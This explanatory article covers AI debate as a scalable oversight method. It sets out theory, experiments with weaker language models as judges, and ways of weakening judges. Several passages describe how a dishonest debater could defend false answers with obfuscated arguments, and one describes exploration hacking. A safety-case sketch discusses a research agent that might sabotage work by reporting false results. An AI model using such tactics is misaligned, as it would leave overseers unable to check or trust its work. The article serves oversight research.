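# Testing AI debate with language models as debaters and weaker models as judges

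## Why language models stand in for superhuman AI and its human judge

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. Dialogue systems were then far worse than people at conversation, so the paper used a toy experiment on images of handwritten digits. Researchers have since tested debate with strong language models in place of superhuman debaters and a weaker language model in place of the human judge.

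### Grading work beyond one's own ability

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second model rates highly. The method works only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and a machine can learn these by imitation. People cannot perform other tasks but can recognise when they are done well, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. In a third group, people can do neither, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer contains a flaw too subtle to notice. Training on human ratings goes wrong for this group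 because, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. The problem is still open. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe traditional oversight as increasingly insufficient as AI tasks outgrow people's ability to evaluate them.

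Debate tries to get around the difficulty by using one AI system to expose the faults of another. Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with the board game Go. A novice can't grade a single move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person. But another copy of AlphaZero can supply the best countermove, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score. Arguments might work the same way, with each side looking for the weak point in the other's case until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to settle. This depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, and they say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

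### One debate, step by step

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with the question of where to go on holiday. Two debaters answer it. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. A person who had heard only Alice's answer could not know whether a better destination existed. With both answers, she can at least compare them and notice that Bali sounds warmer.

Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater has no arguments left that it expects to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers because she had forgotten about the passport, and sure of Alaska after Alice's objection because she did not know about the expedited service.

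Suppose Alice has no reply. The judge then follows a simple instruction, for instance to choose whoever said the most useful true thing, and picks Bob. The game is zero-sum, so whatever Bob gains Alice loses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) turn the verdict into rewards by asking a model judge for eight independent votes and giving each debater its share. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Training makes each debater more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Bob is rewarded for finding a real flaw in Alice's answer, so Alice should learn to stop giving answers with flaws that Bob can find.

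A debate of this kind can be short because it follows a single line of dispute, so the debaters don't list Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. If Alice had no reply about the passport and switched her answer to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali had already beaten her original answer. After training, the system can state its answer without any debate.

Debate is fundamentally a training method, yet many experiments involve no training. They instruct existing models to argue and look at the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this a proxy, because the theory predicts accurate supervision only from debaters that have finished training against the judge. Many recent experiments also change the roles, so that one model, the proposer, offers a solution and another, the critic, assesses or attacks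 it without giving a rival answer.

### What researchers compare debate with

Researchers usually measure success by judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. An accuracy of 80 per cent means little by itself, since the judge might have reached it without the debate. Researchers therefore also test the same judge under other conditions.

In direct question answering, the judge sees the question and the candidate answers without help from debaters. Carro and colleagues explain that this controls for what the judge already knows, whether from general knowledge or, if the judge is a model, because the test questions were in its training data. The difference between the judge's results with debate and with direct question answering shows how much the debate helps the judge in total. If the experimenters have hidden a text from the judge, they can also test the judge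 with the full text, which gives a rough ceiling on performance.

In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent while the judge questions it. They allowed the consultant twice the length that each debater had, to keep the total amount of argument equal. Any remaining gap between consultancy and debate should therefore come from the presence of an adversary. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

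There is a catch in how the consultant gets its answer. In the original design the experimenters assign it, and assign the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, with the dishonesty that training might produce by accident put in on purpose. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, accordingly define judge accuracy under consultancy as an average over both assignments:

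accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer + accuracy when it defends the wrong one)

A judge who believed every consultant would be right only when the consultant was assigned the correct answer. That happens half the time, so the judge would score exactly 50 per cent. Real systems are not wrong half the time. In open consultancy the AI chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always believes it scores whatever the consultant scores. If the consultant picks correctly nine times in ten, the judge scores 90 per cent.

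Assigned consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024. For that reason, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal chose open consultancy as their main baseline in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Their consultant generates and defends its own solution, so the comparison isolates what a critic adds. They also ran versions with only the opening statements, to separate the value of the first critique from that of later exchanges. They replaced plain accuracy with a score that averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, because a judge who approves everything scores high on accuracy whenever most solutions are right. The meaning of a reported win for debate depends on these choices, and the baseline is the first one to look for.

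### What stands for what

In one debate from the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, language models stood in for the superhuman debaters and the human judge. The problem stated that *y* = ¾*x* and *x*^*y* = *y*^*x*, and asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of *x* + *y*, written as a fraction in lowest terms. The model playing Alice derived 448/81 for *x* + *y* and answered 529. The model playing Bob cast vague doubt on a step of calculus without naming an error. Alice defended the step, and a deliberately weakened judge ruled in her favor. The experimenters already had the answer, so they could confirm that the ruling was correct.

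| In the situation of concern | In the experiment | In the mathematics example |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system more capable than any person | A strong language model, as debater | A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| The human supervisor | A weaker language model, as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, weakened further |
| A question whose answer nobody can check | A question whose known answer the judge does not see | A competition-style problem |
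| The truth of the matter, which nobody has on file | An answer key that the experimenters use for scoring | The reference answer |
| The supervisor's unaided opinion | Direct question answering | The judge model solving the problem alone |
| Ordinary feedback on a single AI's answer | Consultancy, or a judge rating the answer with no critic | The judge reading Alice's solution only |

The experiments need the answer key even though they are meant to study questions that nobody can check. Without it, the experimenters could count how often each debater won but not how often it should have won, and a debater that had learned to mislead the judge would have the same record as one that had learned to inform it. Kenton and colleagues (2026) use the key only for measurement and keep it out of debate training, reasoning that anyone who had such answers in real use would train on them directly and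 not need a judge.

Requiring an answer key excludes the tasks for which Kenton and colleagues think debate is most necessary, such as summarising very long documents, open-ended research and value-laden trade-offs. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and abstract puzzles because tests or a hidden solution settle whether an answer is right, and they treat the extension to less checkable work as a hypothesis.

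The second row of the table also involves a choice about how the debaters are better than the judge. Geoffrey Irving told Quanta Magazine, in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that debaters must be better than the judge, but that what "better" means depends on the task. A judge may lack information that the debaters have, or may have all of it but reason less well. Experiments of these two kinds have given different results.

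### From sandwiching to weak models as judges

The experimental logic predates its use with model judges. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) asked how researchers could practise supervising superhuman AI using the models they already had. She suggested finding a task on which a model is better than some people and worse than others, so that it is "sandwiched" between the two groups. The less capable group then tries, with whatever help the model can give, to reproduce the judgements of the more capable group. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, or people who know only one of two languages might supervise a translator. In the discussion beneath the post, Cotra endorsed the strict condition that no data from the experts be used in training, because success that depended on such data would not show whether the method works when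 there are no experts to ask.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed the suggestion into a full design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In an inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs the task reliably. In an outer loop, experts check whether the non-experts were right to be convinced, and the researchers revise the method and try again. The aim is a method reliable enough that the inner loop succeeds at the first attempt, without experts to catch mistakes.

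Their own trial was simpler. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot they knew was unreliable, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One set of questions came from specialised exams, and the other was about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult.

| Percentage of answers correct | Examination questions | Timed story questions |
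|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model scored higher than either the people or the model alone, and closed somewhat more than half the gap between their unaided score and the experts'. The trial was small, with four participants counted per task after the researchers dropped one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system could. Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method adequate for more capable systems, since participants sometimes accepted false claims that the model made confidently. They did show that existing question sets could support experiments of this type.

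Debate researchers then varied who played the debaters and judges. Michael and colleagues kept human judges and used skilled human debaters as a proxy for powerful future AI. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and tested both human and model judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used models in every role, and said they replaced the non-expert people to lower costs and iterate faster. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original proposal, had presented model judges as a temporary step, with humans later replacing the models "that metaphorically represent humans". By 2023, using models in place of people had become a method in its own right, and not only for debate. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reported using a small model to supervise a much larger one, as an analogy for people supervising superhuman AI. Researchers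 still run sandwiching experiments with people. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for instance, the non-experts are users who direct a coding model without being able to check its work.

Using models in place of people saves a lot of human time. Michael and colleagues needed 19 people and about six months to collect their debates. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges, kept 21, and used over a thousand hours of their time to gather 6,476 judgements. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used models in every role and covered nine tasks and several protocols in roughly five million model calls, including those for the debaters' speeches. Carro and colleagues used both human and model judges in one study, and analysed 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 model decisions.

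Training increases the demand for judges further, because every attempt the debaters make needs a verdict. At eight votes per attempt, a panel of people would struggle to judge them all. Irving and colleagues anticipated this shortage in 2018 and proposed training a model to predict human verdicts, so that people would judge only a fraction of the debates. Kenton and colleagues (2026) go further and suggest that developers may naturally come to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next. A weak model would then be the actual supervisor, and an experiment with a weak model as judge would test the arrangement used in practice. When the weak model represents a person, the experiment also assumes that the two respond to arguments in the same way, but Carro and colleagues found that debate made human judges more accurate without a comparable gain for weaker models in most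 settings.

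## What theory predicts for a judge of limited ability

The case for debate began with a theorem about an idealised judge. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that has limited time, gave the debaters unlimited computing power, and asked which questions the judge could settle. They used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to answer this.

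### A fast judge and two perfect debaters

The judge runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer the questions in a class called P. With evidence from one very capable system, it can also settle questions in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check even when they are slow to find. For example, completing an enormous sudoku grid may take a very long time, but checking a completed one is quick.

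An opponent extends the judge's reach again. Write *H* for the judge's verdict on a question *q*, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. With Alice alone, she needs some statement *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. Once Bob can reply, she needs a statement that survives every reply *y* he could make:

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between optimal players settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. One such problem is determining who wins a Go game of limited length under perfect play.

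| Help available to the judge | What the judge can settle | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|
| None | P: answers it can work out | Imitating human answers |
| One optimal system | NP: answers it can check | Training on human ratings |
| Two optimal opponents | PSPACE: answers that survive every line of attack | Debate |

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all sixteen. Alice must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

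1. Alice says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half.
2. She says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes 13 to 16.
3. She says there is one in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16. Bob disputes the latter.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob disputes 15, the judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge has done four additions and tested one number. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her two counts must add up to the total, so at least one count is false in every round. If she had answered six, she could have given true counts in every round, and Bob would have had nothing to dispute. Because each round halves the range, 30 rounds are enough for about a billion numbers.

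The result depends on optimal play. Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and for a large range he may have to count the primes himself. The judge must also decide the last step correctly. A judge who thought 15 was prime would have ruled for Alice however well Bob had played. The judge in the theorem is therefore weak only in how much computation it can do, and it makes no mistakes in the computation it does.

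Under these conditions a lie is always harder to defend than to refute, because every lie has a weak point that Bob finds. But Irving and colleagues present the complexity results only as analogies. They hope that training will bring the debaters close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but they do not prove that it will. Debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer a dishonest opponent, and then start losing to one.

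If the analogy holds, a weak judge should do much better with strong debaters than alone. This requires that the judge be reliable on small questions and that the debaters be able to find each other's errors, and the second requirement turned out to be a serious problem.

### Arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems with people as both debaters and judges. They found fixes for several dishonest tactics. One tactic was to use an ambiguous term and choose a convenient meaning later. They countered this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent that has not seen the later exchanges. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

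They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Fast tests can show that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors efficiently.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into two ranges, chosen so that the factor seems equally likely to be in either, and claims that neither range contains it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, because if he could reliably tell, he could keep halving the range until he found the factor. He guesses, Alice splits that range the same way, and they continue. After ten rounds, the chance that the disputed range contains the factor is 1 in 1,024, so the judge will almost certainly end up checking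 a true claim.

Bob can offer his own honest argument, made up of the result of a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. But Alice can reply that one of its steps must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, but so will nearly every step in Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than checking Bob's proof. They were more worried about a general method for defending a false answer. The debater picks a related claim that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, then asserts both the claim and that it implies the answer. The debater then defends each assertion the same way. In their formal-logic version, each round doubles the number of claims, and exactly one of them remains false.

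They could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied, although they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Honest arguments were long too. Two honest argument trees had around 30 claims each when less than half of each tree was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident of a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably an unreasonable demand on a judge. Reaching that confidence would be harder still for a judge whose reasoning experimenters had deliberately weakened.

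They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could have checked with that power. The class of problems that debate can decide shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which resembles NP except that the judge may use random checks and occasionally err. Many well-founded beliefs fall outside MA. For example, an expert can be justifiably 90 per cent confident in a claim without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

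### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) keep Alice from hiding an error by making her write out her complete reasoning. Bob checks it and names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Alice's trick with RSA-2048 fails under these rules because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

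If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, which is not much more. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater has the advantage even over an opponent with unlimited computing power.

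A second version allows for disagreement among people. In one example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and must decide whether one study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice estimates that three-quarters of people would say yes. If Bob objects, human raters answer the question, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her estimate. This method works only when small errors in such estimates don't change the conclusion. Small errors have little effect on an average over many answers, but a single error can change whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even.

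The protocol still assumes that a complete argument exists which people could verify if they had enough time, and that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. The judge must also be right about the disputed step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some of the questions. The protocol also requires more work up front. A coding model, for example, would have to document how and why every part of its program works before anyone challenged it, whereas in the original form of debate the two sides could go straight to the part in dispute.

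### Putting probabilities on the claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims and gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns them probabilities and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and in the last round the judge decides what remains. During the debate, Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction.

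Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims, the error falls to about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove that for any given Alice, some Bob can do this against her with comparable computing effort. They construct him by adjusting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. This requires access to the truth, so the construction shows that a suitable Bob exists but can't be used to train one. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

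Besides having a true answer, an honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable. This means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where a small ρ means a robust argument. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. When the conclusion follows the majority of a set of studies and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An earlier definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

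If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true answer, she loses. An ordinary mathematical proof is unstable in this sense, because every step has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this limits the protocol's usefulness and not its safety, because the protocol rejects good arguments without rewarding bad ones. In the discussion beneath Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but said she did not think it solved her original examples. The difficulty in those examples was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not solve it. Irving agreed that the paper should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. He also explained that the two debaters need similar abilities, since a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob could not handle.

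In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

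Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob has slightly better than a one-in-four chance of picking one of these without knowing anything about the papers. If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, as few as one of the 50 may be wrong, but Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

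In general, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, so his chance of catching it after *d* levels is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that chance is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 3,100 repetitions would be enough to catch the lie with 95 per cent probability. By comparison, checking every branch of a five-level tree with 99 subclaims at each split would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

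Here honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas under prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The guarantee also covers every individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only to answer questions. Long arguments in which every step matters therefore remain out of reach unless someone finds a different way to use human judgement.

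### Whether debaters can learn the winning strategy

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but not that training finds them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, in prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Much stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final subclaims. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every iteration to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover every fifth iteration to increase its reward.

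Neither role improved reliably. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, while the prover's average reward was mostly negative and it behaved almost the same as the untrained model. The larger models were not consistently better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent even though it could see the passage. The judging models' rewards were also noisy and only weakly related to correctness. The theory assumes accurate estimates, stable arguments, best responses and a reliable judge, and Guan and Hou found problems with each.

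Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, not just to scale, but their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. They list small models and shallow debates as likely contributors, and the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations. They did not test obfuscated arguments. The judge was also stronger than the debaters, whereas scalable oversight is meant for judges weaker than the models they oversee. Their results are better evidence that training models with the protocol is hard than that the protocol cannot work. Other researchers have had more success training models in ordinary debate.

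Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), analyze a mathematical model in which the debaters start out not knowing how the judge decides. The debaters receive a series of questions and learn only the verdict after each debate, never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposing debaters cannot learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate to find out how the judge decides can learn to do so after only a fixed number of mistakes. Competition, which the original theorem relies on to expose lies, can therefore hinder learning.

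They also show that a few judging errors can cause many more mistakes by the debaters. For any number *d* greater than 1, there are problems that debaters can learn with *d* mistakes when every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes rises at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. By contrast, in standard online learning, where the learner sees the true answer after each attempt, the long-run error rate can fall to about the rate of bad feedback. The debate problems are worst cases built for the proof, so they do not show how often real debates behave this way. But they give a reason to care about a weak judge's errors during training, beyond their effect on the final accuracy score.

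### Which assumptions a weak-judge experiment can test

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for debate to make a real system safe. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results.

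The argument has four main claims: training has made the agent good at debate, an agent that is good at debate gives correct answers most of the time, its error rate does not rise once it is in use, and the errors that remain cannot add up to a disaster. These claims rest on narrower assumptions, some of which an experiment with a weak judge can test.

| Assumption | Evidence that Buhl and colleagues propose | What a weak-judge experiment can do |
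|---|---|---|
| An honest winning strategy exists at realistic cost | A mathematical proof | Show whether particular debaters find one |
| Training has converged | Rewards that level off | Test it, if the experiment trains the debaters |
| Debaters are not deliberately avoiding winning strategies | None yet | Look for signs, without ruling it out |
| Obfuscated arguments do not win | A proof for the chosen protocol | Test it on questions with known answers |
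| Small errors do not overturn conclusions | None yet | Test it on particular arguments |
| The human judge has little systematic error | Trial debates | Test it only with people as judges |
| A model judge reproduces human judgement | Tests of whether the model could deceive | Test it only by comparison with people |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training during deployment | Nothing direct |
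| Remaining errors are tolerable | Limits on what the agent can do | Nothing |

The third assumption concerns exploration hacking, which is Buhl and colleagues' term for a model avoiding a strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a model might avoid a strong counterargument that it does not want people to know about. As one check, they suggest holding Alice fixed and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, that is evidence that she was not avoiding better strategies during training. Weak-judge experiments could include this check, but Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees, which they call a major gap. They do not think a strong safety argument based on debate is possible at present. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for tending to justify a system after development,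 whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

Even the testable assumptions can be tested only on questions that have an answer key. Buhl and colleagues accept that a judge's accuracy in mathematics might not carry over to questions without one, such as which research direction is most promising. They also don't know how low a judge's systematic error would have to be, and this can't be determined from an experiment that reports only judge accuracy.

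## How the judge is made weaker than the debaters

The theorems limit only how long the judge can compute. An experiment needs an actual judge that would get many questions wrong on its own. Researchers produce one by withholding evidence or tools, choosing a less capable model, restricting how much the judge can reason, or giving it a false belief. These methods imitate different human limitations, so a result from one may not hold for another.

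### Three regimes and their baselines

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Khan and colleagues sort debate experiments into three regimes by how the judge differs from the debaters.

| Regime | What separates them | Example | Baseline for debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-asymmetric | The judge is a weaker model | GPT-4 Turbo debaters, GPT-3.5 Turbo judge | The judge answering alone, with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning |
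| Information-asymmetric | The judge cannot see the evidence | GPT-4 Turbo in every role, with the text hidden from the judge | Consultancy |
| Symmetric | Nothing | GPT-4 Turbo in every role, with the same material | The same model answering alone, with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning |

Under capability asymmetry, the judge has all the material it needs, so debate is useful only if the judge does better with it than it can alone. Under information asymmetry, that comparison is too easy, because a judge who has not seen the text will probably gain from almost any contact with someone who has, including a consultant who faces no opponent. The symmetric regime tests whether a model can improve its own answers by arguing with itself, rather than whether it can supervise a stronger system. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro as both debater and judge on questions with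 no hidden text, and concluded that the result had little bearing on scalable oversight.

Khan and colleagues chose information asymmetry after finding no gains in the other two regimes. When Claude 2 judged debates between copies of GPT-4, it did no better on MMLU, a broad exam of school and college subjects, than it did alone. They suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments. Hiding a text from the judge let them use their strongest model as the judge. It also forced the judge to rely on the debaters, whereas a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge.

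### Ways to weaken the judge

| Method | Human limitation it imitates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the source text | No access to the evidence, or no time to read it | Any difference in reasoning |
| Using a smaller or older model | Less knowledge and skill | Errors that people make and small models do not |
| Removing chain-of-thought, or capping the response | Little time to think | Any difference in knowledge |
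| Withholding tools | No suitable instruments or software | Whatever the tool does not help with |
| Instilling a false belief | Misconceptions, and attachment to earlier opinions | Real ignorance, since the model may still know the truth |

Khan and colleagues hid the source text from the judges and used science fiction stories, most from the 1950s to the 1970s, that the judges were unlikely to know. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds did. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

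A real supervisor may have no program that verifies quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people overseeing superhuman AI would have a comparable tool. They also note that judges in the earlier experiments did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Some of the benefit credited to debate in these experiments may therefore come from the verified quotations.

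Kenton and colleagues also used GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, both with and without hidden material. In one version, only the debaters saw an expert's explanation of the right answer, and in the other nobody did. The questions stay the same while the type of asymmetry between debaters and judge changes, although an explanation of the answer is unusually helpful evidence.

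A smaller or older judge creates a broader gap. Kenton and colleagues had four models judge debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Elasky and colleagues paired models from the same family, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But a weak model has failings that have little to do with knowing less than the debaters. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo often changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, and it became less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds. Human judges reading the same kind of transcript were much less sensitive to the order of the answers.

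Chain-of-thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Kenton and colleagues let the debaters reason privately in this way but told the judge to give only its answer. When they let the judge reason too, its accuracy either fell or did not change significantly. They suggest that the judge's own reasoning may have led it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. Experimenters therefore need to measure whether removing chain-of-thought weakens a judge, rather than assume that it does.

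Capping the length of the judge's response gives finer control over how weak the judge is. The judge may run out of room before it finishes working through a problem. The effect depends on the task, since a cap doesn't weaken a judge that needs only a few lines to spot an error. Limits on the debaters' speeches have a different purpose. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words per argument because model judges tended to favour longer arguments, even when they were worse.

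In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to some of the debaters but not to the judge, on primary-school arithmetic word problems. Testing the same debater with and without the calculator shows how much the tool contributes. A calculator does not help with deciding which numbers to multiply, so the judge was at a disadvantage only in the arithmetic. Kenton and colleagues list the ability to run code among the asymmetries they would like to see tested.

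Carro and colleagues gave model judges a false general belief and then asked them a more specific question. In one case, the belief was that nobody had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The judge then had to decide whether the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights (the true answer) or had paid for exploratory research and then given up on the idea. A judge that accepts the false belief should be more likely to choose the second answer.

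The simplest way to instil the belief was to put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Carro and colleagues also tried adding a persona with demographic details and, in open models, altering the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. To alter them, they extracted activation patterns meant to represent someone with the intended belief and constrained the model's activations along those patterns. With all three methods combined, the judges' answers matched the intended belief 79 per cent of the time on average.

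This method can give a judge a mistaken starting view on a subject it knows well, which hiding information cannot do. But a change of verdict is harder to interpret, because the system prompt told the judge both to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues accept that some of their results may reflect how models balance these instructions rather than whether the debate persuaded them.

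### How to check that there is a gap

An information gap is easy to check by testing the judge with and without the hidden text. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges answered 48 per cent of questions correctly without the story and 92.5 per cent with it. Each question had two options, so 48 per cent is no better than guessing. Hiding the text works less well when the judge already knows the answer, which Kenton and colleagues warn may happen with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles.

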